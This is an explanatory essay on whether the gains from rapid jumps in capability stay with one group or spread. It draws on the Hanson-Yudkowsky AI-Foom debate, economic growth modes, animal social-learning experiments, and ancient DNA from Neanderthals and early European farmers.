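# Whether the gains from a rapid jump in capability stay with one group or spread

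## What does it mean for a jump in capability to stay in one group or spread?

A few times in the past, one species, people or country has quickly become much more capable than its neighbours, and the effects on those neighbours have varied widely. One lineage of African apes acquired language and cumulative culture, meaning learned knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. Its descendants now number more than eight billion, while chimpanzees, among their closest living relatives, gained nothing. Industry, by contrast, began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and within decades Belgium, France, the German states and the United States had factories of their own.

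Biologists and economic historians study these cases for their own sake. Writers on the long-term future study them to ask whether an AI system that suddenly pulled ahead, or the firm or country that owned it, would keep the gains or whether others would soon have them too. The best-known exchange on the subject took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains the full exchange. Early on, Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 percent. Much of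 the later debate was about which past events, if any, were relevant to that probability.

### Rapid transitions

A rapid transition is a change after which capability grows much faster than it did before. Many famous inventions don't qualify. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson leaves out fire, writing, computers and plastics because such innovations come and go within an era without changing its basic growth rate. He calls the changes that do alter the growth rate "singularities", a word that usually implies more. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, divides the singularity claim into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. A rapid transition requires only the first two.

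Hanson finds three such jumps in the human past: the first humans some two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. His growth rates for the eras that followed come from Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so he started from a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated from population. Population is a fair guide to output if most people in most centuries lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones, partly from genetics, and ended up with 54 data points over two million years.

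He then looked for a few exponential curves, each with a fixed doubling time, that together would reproduce this history. A plain sum took four curves, one of which (doubling every 58 years) matched no economy he could readily identify. His preferred fit takes three, and joins each era to the next with the formula

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old economy, y the new one, and a sets how abruptly the second takes over from the first. At a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. A very large a means an instant switch, and an a close to zero a very slow one.

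| Era | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | about 15 years |

Unlike the others, the 6.3-year doubling time was a forecast, because in Hanson's preferred fit the industrial economy does not overtake the older one until 2020. He explained the 15-year doubling he saw around him as the middle of a long, slow changeover. So far the forecast looks wrong. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a doubling time of 19 years. Hanson's estimates of *a* have held up better as description. He got 2.4 for the sharp transition to farming and 0.094 for the very gradual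 transition to industry. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other grow, as better farming freed workers for the factories and factory technology improved farming.

The first of the two jumps in growth was roughly 250-fold, and the second was 60-fold to 140-fold, depending on the figure used for industry. Hanson reasoned that another jump of that size would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Two ratios are a small sample, and Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern would not continue at one quarter to one half.

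David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fits much the same history with one equation instead of separate eras. In its simplest form, the growth rate of output is s·y^B, where y is the size of the world economy and s is a constant. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, using output figures going back to 10,000 BCE. Farming and industry then appear as small fluctuations around a single accelerating curve. On this curve, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman takes this as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal prediction. He also points out an awkward implication of Hanson's curves, which is that the growth that became industry must already have been under way among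 ape-like ancestors two million years ago, though too small to see.

Which of the two accounts is right matters a good deal for forecasting but little for the definition. Karnofsky (2021), in *a note on historical economic growth*, regards it as undisputed that, on either account, the industrial era has been far shorter than earlier eras and has grown far faster. Both curves track total world output, so neither can show who gained from the growth.

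Yudkowsky objected to using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, telling Hanson that this was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought farming set too low a standard, and the only event he considered comparable in size to a self-improving AI was the first molecule that copied itself. Hanson replied that his categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. They never settled this disagreement, which is a large part of why they drew such different conclusions from the same history.

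### Capability, income and domination

In the blog post *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson first tried to work out who had gained from each transition by counting descendants. At some points in prehistory, at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive. The first farmers had a smaller advantage. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers account for something like 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and locals who learned to farm account for the rest. Western Europe held about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and about 4 percent in 2008. Even counting emigrants, Hanson doubted that more than half of living people descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and he put their gain at less than a factor of 2.5. (Going from 18 to 50 percent is a factor of about 2.8, but the estimate is rough.) So the first movers' advantage seemed to shrink with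 each transition.

One writer granted that Western Europe had gained more in GDP than in descendants. A reader objected in a comment that the inequality that matters is one of power. They were talking about different things, and much of the writing on AI has the same confusion. It helps to ask separately who has the capability, who receives the income from it, and who can dominate the others.

In Hanson's forecast for machine intelligence, capability and income would go to different groups. He expected machine intelligence to arrive through whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand or less, so copies would soon do most of the world's work. The copies would have the capability, but the income would go to others, because copies would multiply faster than wealth and drive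 their own pay down to the rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power and a network connection. Owners of land, and of the businesses that build and supply the machines, would see their fortunes grow about as fast as the economy. Who would hold power over whom is a separate question. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson leaves it to local politics whether the copies are legal slaves, undocumented workers or free minds in debt, and he thinks a war between them and humans is unlikely so long as the two are well integrated in one economy.

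Showing that AI capabilities will spread quickly from lab to lab therefore answers the first question but may not address the other two.

### Four routes, and several kinds of group

Here, "front-runner" means whoever is ahead during a transition, whether a group, a firm, a state or an AI system. Its new capability can spread to others by four routes, and the position in which it and the others end up depends heavily on the route.

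Capability spreads by imitation when others learn to do what the front-runner does. The front-runner keeps the capability but is no longer the only one that has it. Followers lag by the time they need to reach a level the front-runner has already reached. Hanson's farming figures mostly reflect imitation, since locals picked up the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive.

Trade gives others a product but not the ability to make it. A country that buys tractors eats better but still cannot build them. The seller keeps the capability and earns money from it, while the buyer gains whatever the product is worth beyond its price and depends on the seller for the next one. Trade can lead to imitation when a buyer takes the product apart to learn how it is made.

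Displacement means that people who have an innovation multiply and replace those who lack it. A capability may spread across a continent this way while the people already living there gain nothing or die out. On a map showing only where farming was practised at each date, displacement and imitation could look the same. Hanson argues in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that displacement is the main way innovations spread when lineages cannot share information, and that it matters less as they get better at sharing.

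Finally, others may make the same discovery independently. The front-runner then loses its monopoly and gets nothing in return, though it keeps a head start. Independent discovery is more likely the larger the foundation the rivals shared before the jump, such as genes, published science, training data or hardware.

Leakage occurs when a front-runner's innovations pass to others, whether or not it wants them to. Imitation usually involves leakage, and so does a customer taking a product apart. Independent discovery does not, so a front-runner that guards its secrets perfectly may still lose its lead. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, to show what a determined front-runner would have to attempt. UberTool sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and uses its tools to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The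 plan works only if nobody copies the tools or invents equivalents in the meantime.

Whether a gain has stayed in one group also depends on which group one means. It could be a species, a people, a country, a firm, a single AI system, or a lineage of AI models built on one another. For industry, the answer differs with the size of the group. No single British firm came to dominate the world. In Hanson's account, Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially relative to everyone else. He attributes this to interdependence, since parties that rely on each other find it harder to displace each other. An AI technique that every laboratory in one country knows and no laboratory abroad can reproduce has spread among firms but stayed within a nation. A technique that all AI systems share but that brings people no benefit has spread only among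 machines.

The scale of the group also affects Hanson's trend. His human case starts with a band of a few thousand, his farming case with migrating populations, and his industrial case with a sizeable part of a continent. A group that begins with 18 percent of the world's people can multiply its share by at most about 5.6, at which point it includes everybody, whereas a small band can multiply its share hundreds of times. Some of the shrinkage is built into the comparison, but probably not all of it, because the actual multiple of 2.5 is well short of 5.6.

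### Terms from the AI debate

Most of the AI scenarios build on an idea from the British statistician I. J. Good (1966). He described an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

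A takeoff is the period in which AI rises to and beyond human ability. It is local if one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, and global if many advance together. Whether a takeoff is local or global is a separate question from how fast it happens. Hanson expects an economy that doubles within weeks, which is faster than almost any other economist would consider possible, but he still expects the takeoff to be global.

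The philosopher Nick Bostrom added two terms for the political side of the question. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. What counts as decisive changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A singleton might form without conquest if all advanced societies came to hold the same values. It could also result from a decisive lead, and Bostrom points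 out that the holder of such a lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that the holder's security depends on. Imitation and independent discovery would then stop spreading the capability.

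## Why did chimpanzees, so close to us in genes, gain nothing from the human jump?

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Both lines inherited their genes from one ancestral species. The human line later developed cumulative culture, but none of it reached chimpanzees. Genetic closeness to the group that made the jump was therefore not enough to secure a share of the gains.

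During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue called *Surprised by Brains*. Its two speakers have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never seen an intelligence, and they disagree about what the new "hominids" will do with language. The Believer predicts that brains building on one another's work will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic has only seen natural selection produce complex things, over millions of years, and finds the forecast ridiculous.

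The Skeptic then asks why hominids alone should take off. Chimpanzees branched off only a few million years earlier and share 95 percent of the genome, so almost all the evolution that shaped hominid brains also shaped chimpanzee brains. If hominids are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 percent as good at it. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, hominids will still gain from trading with them, according to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the standard explanation of why rich and poor countries trade.

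The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth, and that a small difference between brains may make a very large difference to what they can do. The Believer sometimes finds this hard to believe too, and offers several guesses when pressed for a reason. Learning might compound during childhood, being slightly better at abstraction might lead to solutions much faster, or a single missing part might matter as much as it does between walking and flying.

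The reader knows how the story ends, so the Believer wins regardless of how good the arguments are. The dialogue shows that one sensible-sounding extrapolation failed badly, but not how often such extrapolations fail. The dialogue's individual steps are more useful, because we now have evidence on most of them.

### Trade when talking is expensive

Ricardo's argument for trade works even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in a ten-hour day a human can gather ten baskets of fruit or ten bundles of firewood, and a chimpanzee can gather four baskets or one bundle. For each bundle gathered, the human gives up one basket of fruit and the chimpanzee gives up four, so the chimpanzee should pick fruit and the human should collect wood. If they trade two baskets for each bundle, the chimpanzee gets two bundles for its four baskets, twice what it could have gathered alone. The human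 spends two hours on those bundles and gets fruit that would have taken four hours to gather.

If the human also has to spend two hours a day showing the chimpanzee what to do, keeping it at the task and settling the exchange, that uses up the human's entire gain. The human could bargain harder, because the chimpanzee would accept anything above the single bundle it could gather alone. At that limit the human gets four hours' worth of fruit for one hour's work, so the arrangement can yield at most three hours a day. If communication takes longer than that, no terms would leave both sides better off, even though the chimpanzee still has a comparative advantage in fruit.

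This supports the Believer only if each new idea, or each new pupil, takes the full training time again. Slow learning alone isn't enough, because people would recover a single investment of 900 hours in 300 working days, and the time spent per animal would fall further if the trained chimpanzee could teach others. People have long put this kind of time into training dogs and horses.

The Skeptic also conflates trading goods with trading ideas. A chimpanzee that traded fruit for firewood still couldn't make a fire. Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't cover the option of humans driving the chimpanzees out and picking all the fruit.

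### How much do shared genes count for?

Geneticists have several figures for how much DNA humans and chimpanzees share. In the stretches that can be lined up side by side, about 1.2 percent of the letters differ. Inserted and deleted stretches add roughly another 3 percent, which leaves about 96 percent shared, close to Yudkowsky's 95. In 2025, Yoo and colleagues published the genomes of six ape species, with most chromosomes read from end to end, including the repetitive regions that earlier projects had skipped. They found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with another's. For humans and chimpanzees, the figure is 13 to 15 percent.

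The large and small figures for the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees come from different ways of counting. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025), a blog article about evolution, gives an example of a sixty-letter stretch in which one letter has changed and a block of nine letters is present in only one species. Two mutations produced this, so the difference is 3.3 percent if geneticists count mutations and 16.7 percent if they count every affected letter. The method that puts humans and chimpanzees 13 to 15 percent apart also finds differences of 8.8 percent among chimpanzees and up to 13.8 percent among gorillas, so a difference of that size does not imply a similar gap in ability.

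Neither 99 percent nor 85 percent would help the Skeptic's case, because no version of the figure for shared DNA measures ability. According to *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, 29 percent of matching proteins are identical in the two species and the rest differ in no more than 1 percent of their building blocks. Much of the difference between the species lies in when and where cells make those proteins. The geneticist David Haussler told Live Science, in *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, that a small change in DNA can greatly alter how cells use a gene, and that this can alter the animal even more. The percentage of shared DNA would not have predicted, for example, that the adult human brain weighs 1,300 to 1,400 grams, about three times as much as the chimpanzee's, which weighs about 400.

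Which changes mattered is much less clear. Yoo and colleagues list several genes found only in humans that other researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex, among them *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), advises caution with all such claims. He recalls that people called *FOXP2* the "language gene" before further work showed that its supposedly rapid evolution in humans was an artefact. Another awkward finding, from 2005 and cited by The Panda's Thumb, is that gene activity differs particularly little between humans and chimpanzees in the brain.

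Chimpanzees share most of their genome with humans, but they had too little time to evolve what they lacked. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything, and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A chimpanzee generation is about 25 years, so four hundred generations take as long as the whole period since farming began. Once humans could pass on improvements by talking, chimpanzees had little chance of keeping up because they had to wait for mutations.

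### Barriers and cascades

In a comment under the dialogue, Hanson offered a simpler explanation than discontinuous returns: useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. When early humans stumbled on key changes to the brain, those changes could not pass to chimpanzees and could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, by contrast, innovations have leaked to others, which has limited what the first holders gained.

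He had already generalized the idea in another post, *Emulations Go Foom*, arguing that life's vast lead over nonliving matter, and humanity's over other animals, came mainly from "the enormous difficulty of leaking innovation info across those boundaries." Farmers' and industrialists' innovations leaked, so their leads were far smaller. On this view, one can forecast the size of a lead by looking for barriers to leakage.

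The extreme case is the origin of life, which Yudkowsky had described a few days earlier in *The First World Takeover*. For billions of years matter formed stars and planets, but a star that burned longer did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule appeared that made copies of itself, with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, so they became common and made errors of their own. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that such a molecule had one chance in 10^30 of forming by accident. Ten billion copies would make the pattern ten billion times easier to find, but he thought the copies mattered far less than the search for better variants that their errors began. Together the copies weighed less than any mountain of the time, yet every living thing descends from that first molecule. Questions about sharing or trading improvements could not arise, since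 there were no outsiders to share with.

Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in this account. The two men could agree because it fits both their views. Hanson sees in it the highest possible barrier to leakage, and Yudkowsky sees the arrival of a new way of producing designs. These two explanations are hard to separate in all of Hanson's cases, because the origins of life and of humans had the highest barriers and also changed the most about how new designs arise. With so few cases, nobody can tell from the record whether the leads were large because the barriers were high or because the innovations were large.

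Ordinary evolution suggests that a barrier to copying does little by itself to make a species dominant. No other species has acquired the trunk from elephants, yet elephants do not dominate the earth. Inability to copy explains why an innovation stays in one lineage, but not why brains turned out to be worth so much more than trunks.

Yudkowsky explains the difference as a cascade, in which one improvement opens the way to the next. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that apes that were better at modelling other minds became better at modelling their own, which supported the nested structures of language. Language may then have brought politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, and later mates may have preferred the witty. Natural selection need not have sped up, because each change happened to be a short step from the last. On this account, chimpanzees gained nothing because the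 cascade never began in their line.

Yudkowsky also describes farming as the start of a cascade. It settled people in one place, which made trade repeatable and led to records of debt, and then to writing. Hanson doubted that writing had caused much of the growth that followed farming. He thought specialisation was a better candidate, though its effect was still hard to see. There is no comparable record for the human brain. Yudkowsky concedes that fossils reveal little about the order of events and that we have only one example. Cascades are also hard to predict, even if they are easy to recognise afterwards.

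Both explanations also overlook that once humans had language, much of what they could do no longer depended on new genes. The species boundary Hanson describes stops genes from spreading, but would not by itself keep chimpanzees from picking up ideas. They could not acquire human brains, but they could watch people and one another.

### What can a chimpanzee learn from another chimpanzee?

Some researchers hold that apes never copy know-how. In their view, each ape reinvents a behaviour for itself, helped by seeing others near the tool or the food, and what looks like a tradition is the sum of these reinventions. If so, a group of chimpanzees could never know more than one clever chimpanzee could work out alone.

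*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group was given a peanut dispenser. To use it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer shut. For three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none of the 66 animals managed it. They did want the peanuts, since each group once broke the lid off. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen learned to use the dispenser. A chimpanzee called Rachel needed to see it done only nine times and went on to do it 926 times, while Renate saw it 406 times and never succeeded. Thieves took many of the recordings from the first three months, so the evidence that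 no chimpanzee succeeded before the training rests partly on the researchers' own observation. The later spread is better documented, and it followed who had watched whom.

So the Believer overstated the case. Two lessons from humans were enough for sixteen chimpanzees to learn the trick, as we would expect if training is needed only once. But a human had devised the trick, and no chimpanzee in either group improved on it.

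Animals don't need a large brain to learn what they could not invent. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. When untrained bees foraged alongside a trained demonstrator for at most 13 hours, 5 out of 15 learned to open the box. The demonstrators were hard to train because bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. As with the chimpanzees, people introduced the technique and the animals then learned it from each other.

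Some animals improve on inherited behaviour. In 1953 a young macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to clean them, and within ten years her troop was washing them in the sea between bites. Pigeons that fly home in pairs find shorter routes if researchers keep replacing one member of the pair. But a single pigeon might have found the final route alone, so this falls short of cumulative culture in the strict sense. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that wild chimpanzees meet the standard, citing their complicated local methods of cracking nuts, fishing for termites and extracting honey from underground. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes his case seriously but points out that nobody watched these techniques build up, so he infers their history from today's differences between sites.

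*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes how Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with several levels of solution. The multi-step solutions spread only among the children, who were also the only ones to do much teaching, imitating and sharing. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes a test of whether chimpanzees would switch to a better method. The chimpanzees first practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked. Once the researchers had made the old method much worse, most of those that could watch a skilled animal did switch, and when the original box came back, most of these combined elements they already knew. So chimpanzees can build on earlier knowledge, but habit usually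 stops them. By contrast, *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of 167 American children aged three to five gave up an inefficient method as soon as they had seen a better one.

Some skills seem out of chimpanzees' reach. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees went through six kinds of instruction, up to full demonstrations, and never made or used a cutting flake. Human ancestors were making such tools more than two million years ago. Four animals is a very small sample, but this is the closest thing to a direct test of the Believer's remark about cost.

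### One brain or a network of brains

If chimpanzees and even bees can learn from others, the human jump may have come from how well people pass things on and how many people take part. The best-known version of this idea is from Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution at the London School of Economics, and Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard. They call human societies "collective brains". New ideas arise mostly from small improvements, lucky accidents and combinations of existing ideas, so they don't require genius. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy, and how varied their ideas are. Tools improve even though most people understand only part of how their own tools work.

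A small calculation illustrates how this would affect the Skeptic's 95 percent. Suppose every master of a craft teaches two learners, and a learner picks up each step correctly with probability 0.99. A technique of n steps survives if, on average, at least one learner gets all of it, so 2 × 0.99^n must be at least 1. The longest technique that survives has 68 steps. If the probability falls to 0.95, so that each learner is about 96 percent as good at every step, the limit falls to 13 steps. If each master then teaches four learners instead of two, it rises to 27. The numbers are invented, and real learners notice and repair mistakes. But the calculation gives a specific reason, which the Believer couldn't, why nearly equal learners should end up with very unequal cultures. It also shows that more contact can partly substitute for better brains.

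Yudkowsky's example of such a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom set off an average of 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. He was writing about self-improving AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a skill passed from teacher to pupil.

Experiments give less support to the idea that copying has to be accurate. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked people to make baskets that would hold as much rice as possible, in chains where each person followed earlier members. Some chains could imitate, some received teaching, and some could only look at finished baskets. Teaching made the baskets sturdier, but the performance of the baskets improved just as much when people only looked at earlier ones, even though they copied rather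 loosely. This suggests that humans can accumulate improvements without exact copying when they can see from an object how it was made. The participants were modern adults with a lifetime of culture behind them, so the experiment cannot settle what the first toolmakers needed.

Other critics think the account neglects invention. *Not by transmission alone* argues that research on cultural evolution has dealt mostly with how behaviours spread and too little with where they come from. The puzzle-box experiments support this criticism, since the chimpanzees and bees copied well enough but did not find the first solution themselves. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving a tool that relies on a known effect from finding new effects to exploit, such as those of heat or chemistry. He thinks human culture is open-ended because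 of the second process, since getting better at washing potatoes would never lead to metalworking.

No one can yet separate the effect of the social network from the effect of the brains in it. *Animal and human innovation* reports that birds and primates with relatively large brains innovate more often, which suggests that brains matter. But Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that sociality and culture helped to enlarge the human brain, because there was more worth learning. If they are right, brain size is partly a result of the jump. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* cautions that most of the evidence for specially evolved ways of learning from others doesn't test for such adaptations directly. Hunter-gatherers live with many people who aren't relatives and move often between camps. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that this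 arrangement developed in steps and that the mental skills for culture evolved within it.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that humans pulled ahead largely by passing knowledge to one another, which better brains helped make possible. If that is right, the lead belonged to groups rather than individuals, and it depended on those groups staying in contact. A person who grew up without teachers would have had a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's but gained very little from it.

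It also changes what Hanson's barrier consists of. Chimpanzees were kept out because their genes left them unable to take part in the exchange of ideas. Anyone who can take part can join late and catch up. A child born to any living people can master skills that another people invented, without any of the inventors' genes. This would explain why farming and industry spread to other groups so much more than the first human innovations did. It also makes Neanderthals, who had large brains and stone tools, a much harder test than chimpanzees.

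Yudkowsky could accept all this and still expect a barrier to keep humans from sharing in the gains of the next jump. When Hanson asked in the comments what would stop future innovations from leaking, Yudkowsky answered that a person cannot adopt an improved brain design, even if AIs trade such designs freely among themselves.

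## When one human group pulled ahead, did its neighbours learn or were they replaced?

Unlike chimpanzees, Neanderthals and the foragers who lived in Europe when the first farmers arrived could have joined in the culture of the humans who pulled ahead of them. Neanderthals had large brains, made stone tools and could have children with modern humans, and the foragers were modern humans themselves. Both groups could have learned from the newcomers or been replaced by them. Ancient DNA now allows a rough estimate of how much of each happened.

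### Neanderthals and modern humans

The Neanderthal and modern human lines separated more than 500,000 years ago. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and for part of that time they seem to have lived much as modern humans did. *Evidence from Tinshemet Cave in Israel suggests behavioural uniformity across Homo groups* (Zaidner, Prévost and colleagues, 2025) describes burials about 100,000 years old that contained animal bones, stone tools and ochre, a mineral pigment. Both modern humans and Neanderthal-like people lived in the region between 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. Across its main sites, people worked stone in similar ways, relied increasingly on large game and buried their dead with ochre. Zaidner and colleagues think that contact and interbreeding reduced the differences between the groups. Excavators of Üçağızlı II, a cave in Turkey, reached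 a similar conclusion from shell ornaments, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Ancestors Loved Shell Trinkets Just Like Neanderthals*, though they don't know how long the sharing lasted or how far it reached.

Similar customs suggest that ideas could pass between the groups. But they don't show who learned from whom, and both groups may have inherited some habits from common ancestors. The Israeli evidence is also at least 30,000 years older than the meeting in Europe that ended with only modern humans left.

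The later meeting left traces in DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has one full set of chromosomes from each. In every later generation the chromosomes swap pieces, so the Neanderthal stretches get shorter, and their length can be used to estimate how many generations have passed since the mixing. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) applied this method to bones from a cave at Ranis in Germany and a skull from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and estimated that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before these people lived. Assuming 29 years to a generation, and using a radiocarbon age of 43,400 to 46,580 years for one of the Ranis individuals, this dates the mixing to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. All non-Africans whose genomes have been sequenced have this mixing in their ancestry, and present-day non-Africans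 owe 2 to 3 percent of their ancestry to Neanderthals.

Late Neanderthals seem to have inherited hardly any DNA from modern humans. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. If any of them had descended from the arriving modern humans, they would have carried several modern human stretches longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of distance along a chromosome. In the ten Neanderthals the researchers could test, the longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. Counting earlier work, geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals less than 50,000 years old, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor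 only 4 to 10 generations back.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations. Perhaps mixing happened in only a few places, and the modern humans involved spread everywhere while the Neanderthals involved did not. Perhaps the children of mixed couples grew up mostly in modern human groups, or survived better there. Modern human ancestry could biologically enter Neanderthal groups too. According to *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on Neanderthal origins, Neanderthals already got about 5 percent of their ancestry from mixing with the modern human line 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. If mixed children did grow up among modern humans, Neanderthal groups gained nobody who had learned the newcomers' skills from childhood.

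### Why only one of them lasted

Harris and Nielsen (2017), in *Q&A*, called the reasons for the Neanderthals' extinction hotly debated, and they still are. Some geneticists suspected a slow decline, because harmful mutations build up in small populations. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutation and found no significant rise. The Neanderthal whose genome they read in most detail, a woman from Goyet in Belgium, showed no sign of recent inbreeding. So harmful mutations weren't building up towards the end, though they may have been a handicap all along. The two copies of a Neanderthal's genome differed at about 2 sites in 10,000, against 7 or 8 in the modern humans from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, which suggests that Neanderthal populations had long been small.

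Modern humans may simply have outnumbered Neanderthals. In *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) simulated modern humans spreading into Neanderthal territory in Europe, and farmers later spreading into the territory of the modern human foragers. In the runs that reproduced the Neanderthal ancestry of 715 ancient people, fewer than 0.8 percent of contacts between Neanderthals and modern humans led to fertile offspring, and there were between 2.3 and 9.7 modern humans for every Neanderthal. But Tsoupas and colleagues had only tried ratios from 2 to 10, so the DNA hardly narrowed the range, and they had assumed from the start that modern humans were more numerous.

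Better tools or wider contacts may have helped too. Archaeologists still dispute who made many of the tools from this period, so they cannot tell whether Neanderthals were copying modern humans. Researchers linked one style, found across central and northwestern Europe, to modern humans only after getting DNA from bone fragments at Ranis. Modern humans did not always succeed either. The Ranis people belonged to a population of a few hundred, and Sümer and colleagues found no later people who descend from it.

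One group may not have needed a large advantage to replace another. Suppose two equally numerous peoples lived side by side and one grew 0.1 percent a year faster. After 5,000 years, the least time that both groups spent in Europe, it would outnumber the other by almost 150 to one. No excavation could detect such a small advantage. To avoid being replaced, the slower-growing group would have had to learn whatever gave the other its advantage while it still had enough people to benefit.

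### Did the farmers move, or did farming?

Farming spread from the Near East through Anatolia, now part of Turkey, and began to enter Europe about 8,600 years ago. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers brought it or foragers learned it from their neighbours, because the remains of an early farm look much the same either way. The dates of the first farms don't settle the matter, because they show only that farming advanced at about a kilometre a year. In the simulations in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025), this speed hardly changes across the realistic range of rates at which foragers learned to farm.

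DNA from the farmers' own skeletons is more informative, because European foragers and Anatolian farmers had clearly different ancestry. If the first farmers in a German graveyard have Anatolian ancestry, migrants brought farming there, whereas if they descend from the local foragers, those foragers learned to farm. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, the debate turned towards migration when Bramanti and colleagues found that the first farmers of central Europe differed substantially from the foragers there. However, DNA does not easily distinguish a forager who married into a farming village from one who learned to farm next door, because both would leave similar genetic traces.

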